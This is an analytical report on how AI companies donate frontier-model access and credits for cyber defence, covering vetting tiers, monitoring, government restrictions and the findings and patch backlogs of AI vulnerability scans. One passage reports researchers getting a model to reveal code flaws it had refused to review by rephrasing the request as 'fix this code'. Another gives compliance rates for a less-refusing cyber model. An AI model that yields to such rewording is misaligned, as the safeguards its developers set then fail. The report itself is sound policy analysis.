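The strongest argument for a larger share of cash is that many maintainers lack staff. However, companies can give far more in credits. If a token costs a company a fifth of its list price to produce, the company can provide $5 million in credits for $1 million. A recipient with enough staff is better off with the credits, but a team without staff might prefer the $1 million in cash.

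### Gifts without a price

Patch the Planet offers labour and computing, and OpenAI put no dollar value on them. Selected maintainers get a week of a security engineer's full attention, according to Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*. OpenAI also provides accounts for ChatGPT Pro, its premium chatbot subscription, and credits that projects may also spend on ordinary development and preparing releases. It gives conditional access to Codex Security, its tool for security work on code. The programme began with nine named projects, including Python, the Go programming language and cURL, which transfers data over the internet. Engineers had worked on 19 projects by the June announcement.

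Labour of this kind is expensive, and adding more of it costs a company more than running a model again. Trail of Bits assigned its entire security research organisation to the first round. A week of such work may be worth more to a small project than a large balance of credits, but afterwards the project has to carry on with the tools and tests that the engineers leave behind.

Anthropic's OSS Scanner, part of the October Cyber Mission, sends maintainers reports that no person has reviewed. Projects that sign up get regular scans from Anthropic's strongest models. Johnson explains that each report contains an explanation of the flaw, a demonstration that it can be exploited and suggestions for a patch. Some maintainers had already requested unchecked reports, and the scanner now provides them regularly. Skipping the review gets reports to maintainers sooner, but some will be wrong, and the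 maintainer has to find out which.

Constantin also reports that Anthropic limits its liability for the service to $1,000, so a project that broke its own software because of a faulty report could recover very little. The limit leaves maintainers with nearly all the risk as well as the work of checking, though a free service could hardly accept unlimited claims.

The other half of the Cyber Mission may not be a gift. Under the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, Anthropic provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to eleven companies, including the consultancies Accenture, Deloitte and PwC, the security firms CrowdStrike and Dragos, and the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. These companies look for and repair flaws in their customers' systems. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, notes that Anthropic did not specify whether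 the partners get free access to its models or who pays for the computing. If the partners pay Anthropic and charge their customers, the program is an ordinary business arrangement with a public purpose.

### What donors have to report

Project Glasswing is the only pledge in the table with a reporting deadline. Anthropic promised to publish what it had learned within 90 days, by 6 July, along with any repaired flaws and other improvements it could disclose. It published a first update in May. It did not promise to report how much of the $100 million its partners had used. The partners were to share information with each other "to the extent they're able", so they do not have to share anything.

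Anthropic reports its own scans on a public dashboard, which does not track what partners do with their credits.

OpenAI set no reporting requirements for itself or its recipients when it announced the $10 million and the $1 billion. For Patch the Planet, it plans to publish technical reports on selected findings, which would show other defenders how the work was done but not how much help each project received. Recipients have good reasons to keep some things private, because a utility that publishes its unrepaired flaws helps attackers. But both companies could publish how many dollars' worth of credits or subsidised access defenders had used each month, and how many organisations had used them, without revealing any flaws.

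## Who receives access and who decides

A defender who wants donated use of a frontier model for serious security work usually needs separate approvals for the funding and for access to the model. Essential services, nonprofits and maintainers can request a subsidy through OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, a form on which the company warns that applying guarantees neither. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers vetting but no credits, and people on the free plan cannot join. The company's newest restricted model still costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, though that is about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

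Some credits go to security companies rather than directly to the organisations that need protecting. OpenAI reports that the first recipients of its $10 million in credits included Socket and Semgrep, which sell security tools to software developers. Other defenders may therefore benefit only if they use those tools.

### Differential access

In 2025, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, named the idea behind this vetting "differential access." Their *Asymmetry by Design* defines the term as shaping who can use a model's cyber abilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, also from IAPS, raises the concern that attackers may adopt the new tools faster than defenders do. This is plausible because defenders still have to get patches installed.

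The researchers propose three approaches, which become stricter as the risk rises. Under "Promote Access", a developer spreads a low-risk ability as widely as possible and encourages important defenders to adopt it. Under "Manage Access", which is for medium risks, the developer controls distribution and gives certain defenders priority. The strictest, "Deny by Default", shuts out most users, but the researchers still want some defenders to have access so that they can prepare for attackers with similar abilities.

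The strategy works only if the developer judges correctly how dangerous a model is and vetted users neither misuse their access nor have it stolen. It also requires that attackers lack an equally good model, which may not be true for long. Most assessments suggest that China already has such models or will have them in slightly less than a year, according to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*. Defenders must also use their access to fix vulnerabilities, and the IAPS researchers argue in Lawfare that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for achieving this at the organisations that need it most.

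### How a defender gets in

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires vetting for routine work such as reviewing code or patching known flaws. Users need vetting only for legitimate tasks that a company's safeguards would otherwise block, such as checking whether an exploit works. OpenAI introduced its two current access levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, on 10 August 2026, and Anthropic replaced its single level with three on 6 October. In the table, a penetration test is a simulated attack done with the owner's permission, and a dash means the company has published no figure.

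| Level | Main permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Penetration tests of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |
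| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Finding vulnerabilities, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Individuals and organisations | – | – |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Vulnerability research, checking exploits, security testing | Individuals and organisations | – | – |

For Anthropic's Defense level, an individual shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the work. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. It also has to confirm that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys at least every seven days. These keys are codes that let a program use the model, so anyone who stole one could use the model as if they were the vetted defender. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require logins that resist phishing and will no longer accept API keys at this level.

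Applicants for the Red Team level have to show that they test systems for a living. A security firm can qualify with, for example, a recent credit for a CVE record or a recognised accreditation. A small firm that has neither needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. If an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 users in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose access until it is back within the limit.

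The Specialized level is for teams that test systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Anthropic expects Defense Access to be enough for most operators of these systems, and running a power grid does not by itself qualify an operator for the Specialized level. Existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized level and do not need new approval for current models. Anthropic chose many of them before it had a formal application process for Mythos, so they reached the highest level more easily than a newcomer would.

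Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Mythos for customers needs separate permission for each service or product. A town or a small utility without security staff will probably have access to Mythos only through such a firm.

OpenAI began vetting users in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity on a website, while companies can ask their OpenAI representative to approve a whole team, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. In April, OpenAI said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026). Daybreak Red requires separate approval, even for people already in the programme.

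OpenAI puts filters around its models and also trains them to refuse certain requests. The Daybreak Blue access level removes the filters but leaves the training in place, according to *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), though OpenAI warns on its help page that some filters may still apply. The other level, Daybreak Red, instead offers models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

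OpenAI measured how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or getting around a login. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them, and with 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, complied with 95.0%. One request was for a tool that gets past the prompts protecting passwords on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies, which can keep a person logged in to websites. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A tester might use such a tool to show a client what an intruder could take.

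These figures show that "trusted access" can mean very different things. A researcher with Daybreak Blue gets almost no more help with these advanced tasks than a member of the public. However, the figures measure compliance, not how useful the answers were, and most defenders rarely need this kind of help.

Both companies keep changing what each level includes. On 1 September, OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features of Astra, its next model and the first it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). By November, vetted defenders could use Astra's security abilities through the trusted access programme (Cornelißen, *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen*, 2026). That month, OpenAI also introduced a more specialised model, which it says is trained to stay within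 the limits that researchers set (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*).

### Monitoring and loss of access

Because vetting only establishes who someone is and what they say they will do, both companies also monitor use. Anthropic requires members to let it keep their data, and by default its staff can review sessions that an automatic system has flagged. It makes an exception for organisations that already have an exemption from data retention. For everyone else, Anthropic's servers may hold details of unrepaired flaws. Anthropic is working on a system that would let eligible organisations store this data in their own cloud accounts.

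Anthropic forbids some activities at every access level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which make a system unavailable) and mass data destruction. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. OpenAI offers no retries or appeals after a failed verification, and its support staff cannot overrule or explain the result.

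OpenAI also required individual members to protect their accounts with a physical security key by 1 September. Mitchell (2026) writes in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* that anyone who did not would go back to ordinary access. The stronger account protection automatically switched off training on members' conversations. In late October, however, OpenAI told members that from 29 November it would train on Daybreak Blue sessions in personal accounts regardless of that setting. It said it was doing this to improve its protections against misuse. According to Cornelißen, the company exempted business customers from the start but let individuals opt out only after they had criticised the plan.

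Some members had already lost access in August without knowingly breaking any rule. In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user describes losing Daybreak Blue after more than a month of normal use. Support staff blamed a technical issue and told the user to reapply. The user was then judged ineligible, and support said it could not restore the earlier approval. Two others in the thread reported similar problems.

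Five researchers told the news site TechCrunch that they had also lost access, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. OpenAI told one of them that it was "an issue on our end". On its help page, OpenAI apologises and says it "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the affected accounts. This wording suggests the mistake may have been in the original approvals, in which case OpenAI removed these people on purpose. OpenAI does not say on that page how many people were affected, where they lived or what the current requirements are, so outsiders can't tell whether the new check was harder to pass in some countries than in others.

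### What governments decide

The US government became more involved in Anthropic's access decisions during 2026. In April, Anthropic said only that it was discussing Mythos Preview with US officials. It worked with the government, its partners and the security industry for several weeks before adding about 150 organisations on 2 June. Since October, it has reviewed every new applicant for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government". Anthropic has not said whether officials can veto an applicant.

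The government can also cut off access for people whom a company has already approved. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class model with extra safeguards, to the public. It offered the less restricted Mythos 5 to existing users of Mythos Preview. Later that month, the government issued what Anthropic calls an export control directive to suspend all access to both models. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, describes a decision that barred foreign nationals from using them. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a company that cannot tell which users are foreign nationals may have to block everyone.

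The order followed an experiment by researchers at Amazon, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. When Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems, the researchers asked it to "fix this code", and it revealed the flaws. About 100 security experts objected to the order in an open letter, arguing that this request did not really bypass the safeguards and that other leading models could find the same flaws. They had a good point, since a model can hardly repair a flaw without revealing where it is. By 21 August, Anthropic was offering scans with Mythos 5 to business customers.

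Other governments mostly appear as recipients. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, tested Mythos in April. Anthropic later offered access to the EU, and OpenAI decided to give its own cyber model to the European Commission, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received Mythos.

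The organisations Anthropic added in June were based in more than 15 countries, so Chatham House was too sweeping about companies and nonprofits when it wrote that month that the rest of the world was excluded. OpenAI has since offered Daybreak to Ukraine. Still, an organisation's location can count against it. Anthropic said in an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* that it considers the local legal environment and the risk that somebody could force an organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armed forces, intelligence agencies or police. A security firm in a country that Washington distrusts could be refused on these grounds, however good its work is.

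A shortage of computing capacity does not seem to have determined who received access. In June, Anthropic said it was holding back general release because no developer, as far as it knew, had strong enough safeguards. It did not mention capacity. Anthropic does limit how much subscribers can use Mythos, but it applies the same limits to Fable, which is open to the public. It does admit to a shortage in reviewing applications, where high demand has pushed Red Team decisions past the two-week target.

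### Few defenders or many

Anthropic began with about 50 organisations. A small group is easier to monitor, and a leaked exploit has fewer possible sources. Favouring large software makers is also defensible. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack on that partner could affect more than 100 million people. If a large software maker fixes a flaw in a widely used product, everyone who installs the patch is safer, including small organisations that could never have passed the vetting.

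However, this does not help with software that a hospital wrote for itself or a badly configured firewall at a water plant. It also gives a commercial advantage to the firms that receive access. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and security companies were eager to build the best models into their products, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It had about 200 partners, at most about one in a thousand of that number.

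OpenAI presented its programme as the wider alternative. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) quotes Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, telling reporters in April that "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". But OpenAI still limited its more permissive model to vetted users at first, so it was also choosing who got access, though it intended to include more people. Checking thousands of individuals also means relying more on automatic procedures, and the August complaints show that these can go wrong without anyone in support being able to correct the result.

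The two companies' access policies have become more similar since then. Anthropic now accepts individual researchers and maintainers, and OpenAI initially gave only a few testers access to Astra's strongest features. The main remaining difference is in who can use offensive capabilities. OpenAI says approved individuals can get Daybreak Red, while Anthropic accepts only organisations for these.

The R Street Institute argues that AI has not changed the basic task of finding and patching flaws, and that there are better ways to meet the threat than for the two companies to ration their best tools. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, accept the rationing but consider the companies' programmes too narrow, and want the federal government to lead a larger effort. A government would have more reason than a company to include defenders who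 will never become paying customers. But the June order suggests that political control can make access less dependable.

### The case for open-weight tools

Defenders can run an open-weight model without anyone's permission. This is the main attraction of such models for the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 companies and organisations that the chipmaker NVIDIA introduced in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. The alliance's founders argue that defenders should be able to inspect a model, adapt it to their own systems and keep sensitive data on their own machines. They also want to avoid depending on a few suppliers, any of which could fail or withdraw its service.

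Their main example is a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. When its staff tried to analyse the attack, closed AI tools blocked the work because they could not tell defenders from attackers. The company then analysed more than 17,000 actions with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model it ran on its own machines, and contained the intrusion.

The alliance is only partly a rival to the vetted programmes. At least seven of Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners belong to it, including Microsoft, Amazon and CrowdStrike, and its founders say that defenders need both closed and open models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are not on its list of founding members. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in defenders running their own models, because they need chips to do so.

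Attackers don't need permission either, and they can retrain an open-weight model so that it stops refusing requests. IAPS therefore warns against unrestricted access to models with the cyber abilities of a nation state. The alliance's founders agree that people can misuse open models, but say closed ones don't remove the danger because determined attackers will look for other ways to get powerful AI. That is true, but restricting access can still be useful if it stops only some attackers.

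The Hugging Face case supports a more modest conclusion than the alliance draws from it. The company immediately needed a capable model that would not refuse. Vetting could have given it access to one if it had applied in advance, since both companies' defensive levels cover incident response. But even Anthropic's two-day target is too slow for someone who applies during a break-in. An open-weight model that is already installed is a sensible backup, and GLM 5.2 was good enough even though it was not among the most capable models. The case is therefore weak evidence that developers should release the weights of their strongest models.

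## What donated models find

Defenders who get access to a frontier model mostly use it to search code for vulnerabilities. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's own searches of open-source software had produced 37,966 suspected vulnerabilities. Outside reviewers had checked about a sixth and judged nearly all of those to be real. Maintainers have been harder to convince because many of the problems reported to them are ordinary bugs that no attacker could use.

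### How a scan works

In the OpenBSD search, each copy of the model started from a single file. Newer tools do more to plan the search. In May, Anthropic began offering approved customers the tools that it and its partners had used with Mythos Preview. One maps the code, identifies what an attacker would probably target, and sets the model's priorities accordingly. Another starts a group of agents (copies of the model that each examine part of the code), then sorts their findings and writes the reports.

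According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*, the model traces how data moves through a program instead of looking for known patterns. For example, if a network message includes its own length, an agent would follow that number to the line that copies the message into memory and check whether a false length could make the program write past the end of the space it had set aside. Memory errors like this account for most of the CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard.

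The agent then tests its suspicion, ideally by writing an input that should trigger the flaw and running the program on it. Some scans only read the code. In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl, which runs in practically every phone, car and television. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, quotes from the report on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. Agents read 178,000 lines of code, and the model rechecked the source for each suspected flaw before recording it. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team agreed with only one. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned, so rereading the code was unlikely to show that they had been wrongly classed as vulnerabilities.

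Agents also report the same flaw more than once, for instance when two of them reach it from different parts of the program. These duplicates can be hard to remove. In November, Anthropic lowered three totals on its dashboard after discovering that many findings it had already reported were duplicates.

A finished report usually covers the flaw's severity, its likely effect and how to reproduce it, and often suggests a patch. Stenberg complains that the reports are far too long, but he considers AI tools much better than older code analysers. They can detect when a comment contradicts the code it describes, or when the code violates a network protocol. As of May, he had seen them find new instances of familiar kinds of vulnerability, but no new kinds.

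### Where more computing power stops helping

Extra computing power lets a model cover more code and test more of the possible flaws it finds. The testing is especially valuable because it saves people time. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation says that a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done for an engineer" (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*).

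A new scan tends to find less in code that other tools have already searched. Before the Mythos scan, OpenAI's Codex Security and tools from AISLE and ZeroPath had led curl's developers to fix 200 to 300 bugs over eight to ten months. The Mythos report added one vulnerability and about twenty ordinary bugs. Stenberg points out that the earlier tools had an advantage because there were more bugs left to find, and many were easier to find.

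The worst flaws can remain even as the count falls. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw in curl that she had found with the company's new OSS Scanner. Stenberg describes it on daniel.haxx.se as one of curl's worst in a long time. It affects uploads over HTTP/2, a protocol that lets several transfers share one connection. A malicious server could pause an upload, send part of a reply and then cancel the transfer while leaving the connection open. curl would then drop the transfer but keep a pointer to the place in memory where it had stored the transfer's record.

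The program using curl then released that memory, and curl reused it for data arriving from the server. When curl later followed the old pointer, it treated the server's data as the record and ran whatever code the data pointed to. An attacker could in principle take over the program this way, but the victim would have to upload about 135 kilobytes to a malicious server, and several details of memory layout would have to be right, so a crash was much more likely. curl's team rated the flaw high but not critical, a rating it had given only two other curl flaws since 2021.

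The May report had covered curl's HTTP/2 code and found no memory errors. The first scan therefore missed the flaw, unless the developers introduced it over the summer.

Longer searches also produce more reports about improbable uses of the software. Stenberg writes that models construct sequences of curl's options that no real program is likely to use, then report the result as a vulnerability. The number of possible combinations is almost infinite, so a model could keep producing such reports for as long as someone paid to run it.

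The bottleneck is the number of people available to check the results, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Between early September and early November, Anthropic's list of candidate vulnerabilities grew by nearly 12,000, almost twice as many as its reviewers had checked since the programme began. At that point, another million dollars of search credits would mostly add to the candidates waiting for review.

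### What the searches have found

The largest published figure comes from Project Glasswing. About a month into the project, Anthropic reported that the project's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software, and that most had found hundreds each. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

It isn't entirely clear whose findings the 10,000 includes. The opening of the same update credits them to "we and our approximately 50 partners", and Anthropic's own scans had produced 6,202 candidates that the model rated high or critical. If the total included those, the partners would have found only about 3,800, an average of 76 each. But most of them found hundreds, so the figure probably covers the partners alone. Anthropic did not publish a list of the flaws, because many had no patch yet, and did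 not say who had rated their severity.

Results from individual partners are easier to interpret. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Its team considered the false alarm rate better than human testers'. Cloudflare was judging its own code, so it knew which parts an attacker could reach, but it did not publish the number of false alarms.

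Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times the number it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model that anyone could buy. Fixed vulnerabilities are better evidence than a count of candidates, since developers thought each one worth repairing. Mythos Preview also searched after Mozilla had already fixed what Opus 4.6 found. But if Mozilla's engineers spent more time or money on the second search, or had become better at using such tools, part of the improvement was due to them rather than the model.

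Anthropic's own scans covered more than 1,000 open-source projects and had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities by 22 May. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 that the model rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real (90.6%) and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical (62.4%). Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 and estimated that it had already found nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities. This estimate is too high if reviewers started with the most convincing findings rather than a typical sample.

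One of the confirmed flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that forged certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank website that looked genuine to the visitor's device.

OpenAI's contribution is harder to count. Stenberg credits the 200 to 300 fixes in curl to Codex Security and two other tools together, and doesn't give separate figures. The technical reports planned for Patch the Planet will cover only selected findings, so they are unlikely to provide a total either.

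### Why reviewers and maintainers disagree

In November, Anthropic said that 94.2% of its 6,376 checked findings were true positives. A week later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questioned that figure. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, looked at 34 published reports that OSS Scanner had sent to curl. curl's maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, had confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to decide on the other nine.

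The full results came on 18 November. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' initial verdicts on all 45 reports. The maintainers confirmed five low-severity vulnerabilities and classed 36 reports as "just bugs". Three reports described no bug. The last had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, pointed to a real problem, which is close to Anthropic's own rate. Only 11% pointed to a vulnerability. The table compares these verdicts with those on other groups of findings. A dash means no figure is available.

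| Findings checked | Checked by | Real problem of some kind | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,752 rated high or critical by the model, May | Mostly outside security firms | 90.6% | 62.4% confirmed as high or critical |
| 97 rated high or critical, early version of OSS Scanner | Penetration testers | 99% | 88% met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure |
| 6,376 of all severities, November | Outside security firms | 94.2% | – |
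| 5 in curl, May | curl's security team | 40% | 20% confirmed as vulnerabilities |
| 45 in curl, November | curl's maintainers | 91% | 11% confirmed as vulnerabilities |

Anthropic's wording makes the confusion worse. On its dashboard, Anthropic writes that the firms assess whether each finding is "a real bug", but two sentences later it equates a true positive with "a real vulnerability". For curl, 36 of 45 reports were real bugs but not vulnerabilities.

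The findings also differed. Anthropic sends the most serious candidates to reviewers first, whereas curl received 45 unfiltered reports, of which the model had rated 44 as low severity and one as medium. The curl project had also recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability because it was receiving so many reports. Even so, the 80% of reports that were "just bugs" is well above the average of about 43% for vulnerability reports to curl earlier in the year. Stenberg concludes that the reports are of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities.

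VulnCheck also objects that Anthropic's true positive rate has gone up even though Anthropic has marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. Duplicates do not make the rate wrong, because they still describe real flaws. Anthropic also counts a finding as withdrawn if it edits the details and publishes a new entry. But a maintainer gains nothing from a second report of the same flaw, and in the earlier test of 97 findings, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings. So VulnCheck's objection is a good reason not to treat the true positive rate as a measure of useful discoveries.

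Some findings also lose their value while they wait for review. In an earlier analysis for VulnCheck, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

### How serious the flaws are

Garrity also compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%.

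In May, Claude rated only 27% of all its candidates as high or critical. The share in Garrity's sample was much higher because Anthropic prefers to report serious findings first. Choosing findings by their high ratings also picks out cases where the model overestimated, so some gap was to be expected.

Still, Claude does overrate the severity of flaws. The security firms, which Anthropic pays, agreed with a rating of high or critical for only 69% of the flaws from May that they judged to be real. Trail of Bits' engineers noticed the same tendency in OpenAI's models. Garrity suspects that Claude is making generic judgements and would do better with instructions from a specialist in rating severity. OSS Scanner now lets maintainers supply guidance on how to rate flaws and which inputs to treat as hostile.

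People disagree about severity too. curl's *CVE-2026-10536* assigns low severity to a flaw in how curl handled an outdated HTTP/2 feature, because a program must use an extremely rare option to trigger it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10536* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the same flaw 9.8 out of 10, or "critical". Because the option is so rare, curl's rating is probably the better guide for most users, but a company that relies on public databases could have treated the flaw as an emergency.

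### Whether the donated model was needed

Access to a restricted model is worth much less than its price suggests if cheaper models find the same flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) writes that it is "just not true" that Mythos is better at finding vulnerabilities than other models, and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. A reader replied that Schneier could not know this either without those details, which seems fair.

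Stenberg reached a similar view from the May scan. He saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced flaws than earlier tools had, and called the excitement about it "primarily marketing". SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that others in the industry attributed the low count to curl's strong security. curl is an unusually hard target, and one scan by one person is weak evidence of what a longer search would have found.

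A flaw in the outdated HTTP/2 feature allows a more direct comparison. AISLE's *CVE-2026-10536* credits the company with finding it. The flaw was a memory error in every curl release from 7.88.0 to 8.20.0, and curl fixed it in version 8.21.0 in June. Unless the developers had already fixed it in the copy that Mythos Preview scanned in May, the restricted model missed a flaw that another firm's tool found. The flaw was minor, but it shows that the most capable model doesn't find everything the others do.

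Anthropic's results show that earlier models were already very useful. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that Opus 4.6 found more than 500 unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no special prompting. In May, Anthropic acknowledged that many publicly available models could find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones, and were worse at writing exploits.

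Besides Mozilla's result, several tests support the claim that Mythos Preview was stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. It also scored highest on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic tests whose development Anthropic supported. However, these tests mainly measure how well a model attacks a system, and one model can be much better than another at exploiting flaws but only slightly better at finding them.

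None of these tests compared two models on the same code with the same budget. The security company XBOW came closest when it judged that Mythos Preview had "absolutely unprecedented precision" for a given number of tokens. But Mythos Preview's tokens were expensive, so using the same number of tokens does not mean spending the same amount.

Price matters because a cheaper model can make more attempts on the same budget. Suppose a strong model has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a certain flaw in a single run. Over 1,000 runs, its chance of finding the flaw at least once is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A model at a fifth of the price could make 5,000 runs for the same money. If its chance per run were also a fifth as high, it would reach the same 63%, and if its chance were half as high, it would reach about 92%. But if the flaw were beyond the cheaper model's ability, more runs would not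 help. The extra runs would also produce more false alarms for people to check.

Finding many of these flaws therefore probably didn't require Mythos Preview, especially in projects that nobody had searched with AI before. Stenberg expects Mythos and many other models to find huge numbers of flaws in such projects. A commenter on his blog who had used AI tools on HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, recommends running smaller models first and trying one like Mythos only once they find nothing important. That is sensible advice for a volunteer project with limited credits.

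## From a reported flaw to an installed fix

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings from its own scans to open-source maintainers. As far as Anthropic knew, the maintainers had patched 629 of these (12.4%). Companies that use AI models on their own code have repaired flaws much faster.

### Who does the work and who pays

Anthropic pays for the search and the triage. According to Anthropic, the outside security firms reproduce each flaw, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write the report for the maintainer. Under Anthropic's *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, the report includes a draft patch if the company's tools have produced one. The company also promises to contact a project before sending it many findings, so they can try to agree on a manageable pace.

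Maintainers do most of the remaining work, often without pay. They confirm the flaw, write or correct the patch, test it and release a new version. Then everyone who runs the software has to install the update at their own expense. In the table, a dash means Anthropic has published no comparable figure.

| Step | Who does it | Who pays | By 22 May | By 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Anthropic's models | Anthropic | 23,019 candidates | 37,966 candidates |
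| Triage | Outside security firms | Anthropic | – | 6,376 reviewed, 6,009 judged real |
| Private report | Anthropic and the firms | Anthropic | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledgement | Maintainers | Maintainers or their employers | – | 3,635 |
| Patch and release | Maintainers | Maintainers or their employers | 97 | 629 |
| Installation | Users and operators | Users and operators | – | – |

The later steps can require many people. In 2026, the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used to run websites. Another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. OpenAI writes that the response took two months. PHP's maintainers led the patching, while OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped with research and prepared protections before the flaws became public.

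*AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) describes the plan OpenAI then drew up for similar cases. First, maintainers and their helpers confirm the flaw and test a patch, partly by having frontier models look for ways around it. Second, they privately warn organisations that need time to prepare. A distributor, which packages software for others, might adapt the patch to an older release, and a security company might write a filter that blocks attacks on the flaw. Third, they bring in governments, and fourth, more distributors and operators. Fifth, once the patch is out, they publish guidance and help people install it.

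Maintainers have the final say on who gets an early warning. Each additional organisation warned makes a leak more likely, and OpenAI acknowledges that even limited details can reveal a vulnerability. An effort of this size makes sense for critical flaws in a programming language that many websites use, but nobody could repeat it for thousands of ordinary findings.

### How the queue grows

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings to 281 projects. Over the next 164 days, it reported 3,491 more, about 21 a day, while the number of known patches rose by 532, about 3 a day. The number of reported findings without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

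At that rate, the backlog grows by about 18 findings a day. Even if Anthropic stopped reporting flaws, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the ones they already know about.

If a donor paid for twice as much searching and reporting, the backlog would grow by about 39 findings a day. If the donor instead paid for enough help to double the number of patches, the backlog would grow by about 15 a day. To stop it growing, maintainers would have to patch six to seven times as fast, or Anthropic would have to report about 85% fewer findings.

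The queue for triage is growing too. Between 8 October and 2 November, Anthropic added nearly 9,000 candidates but reviewed only a few hundred.

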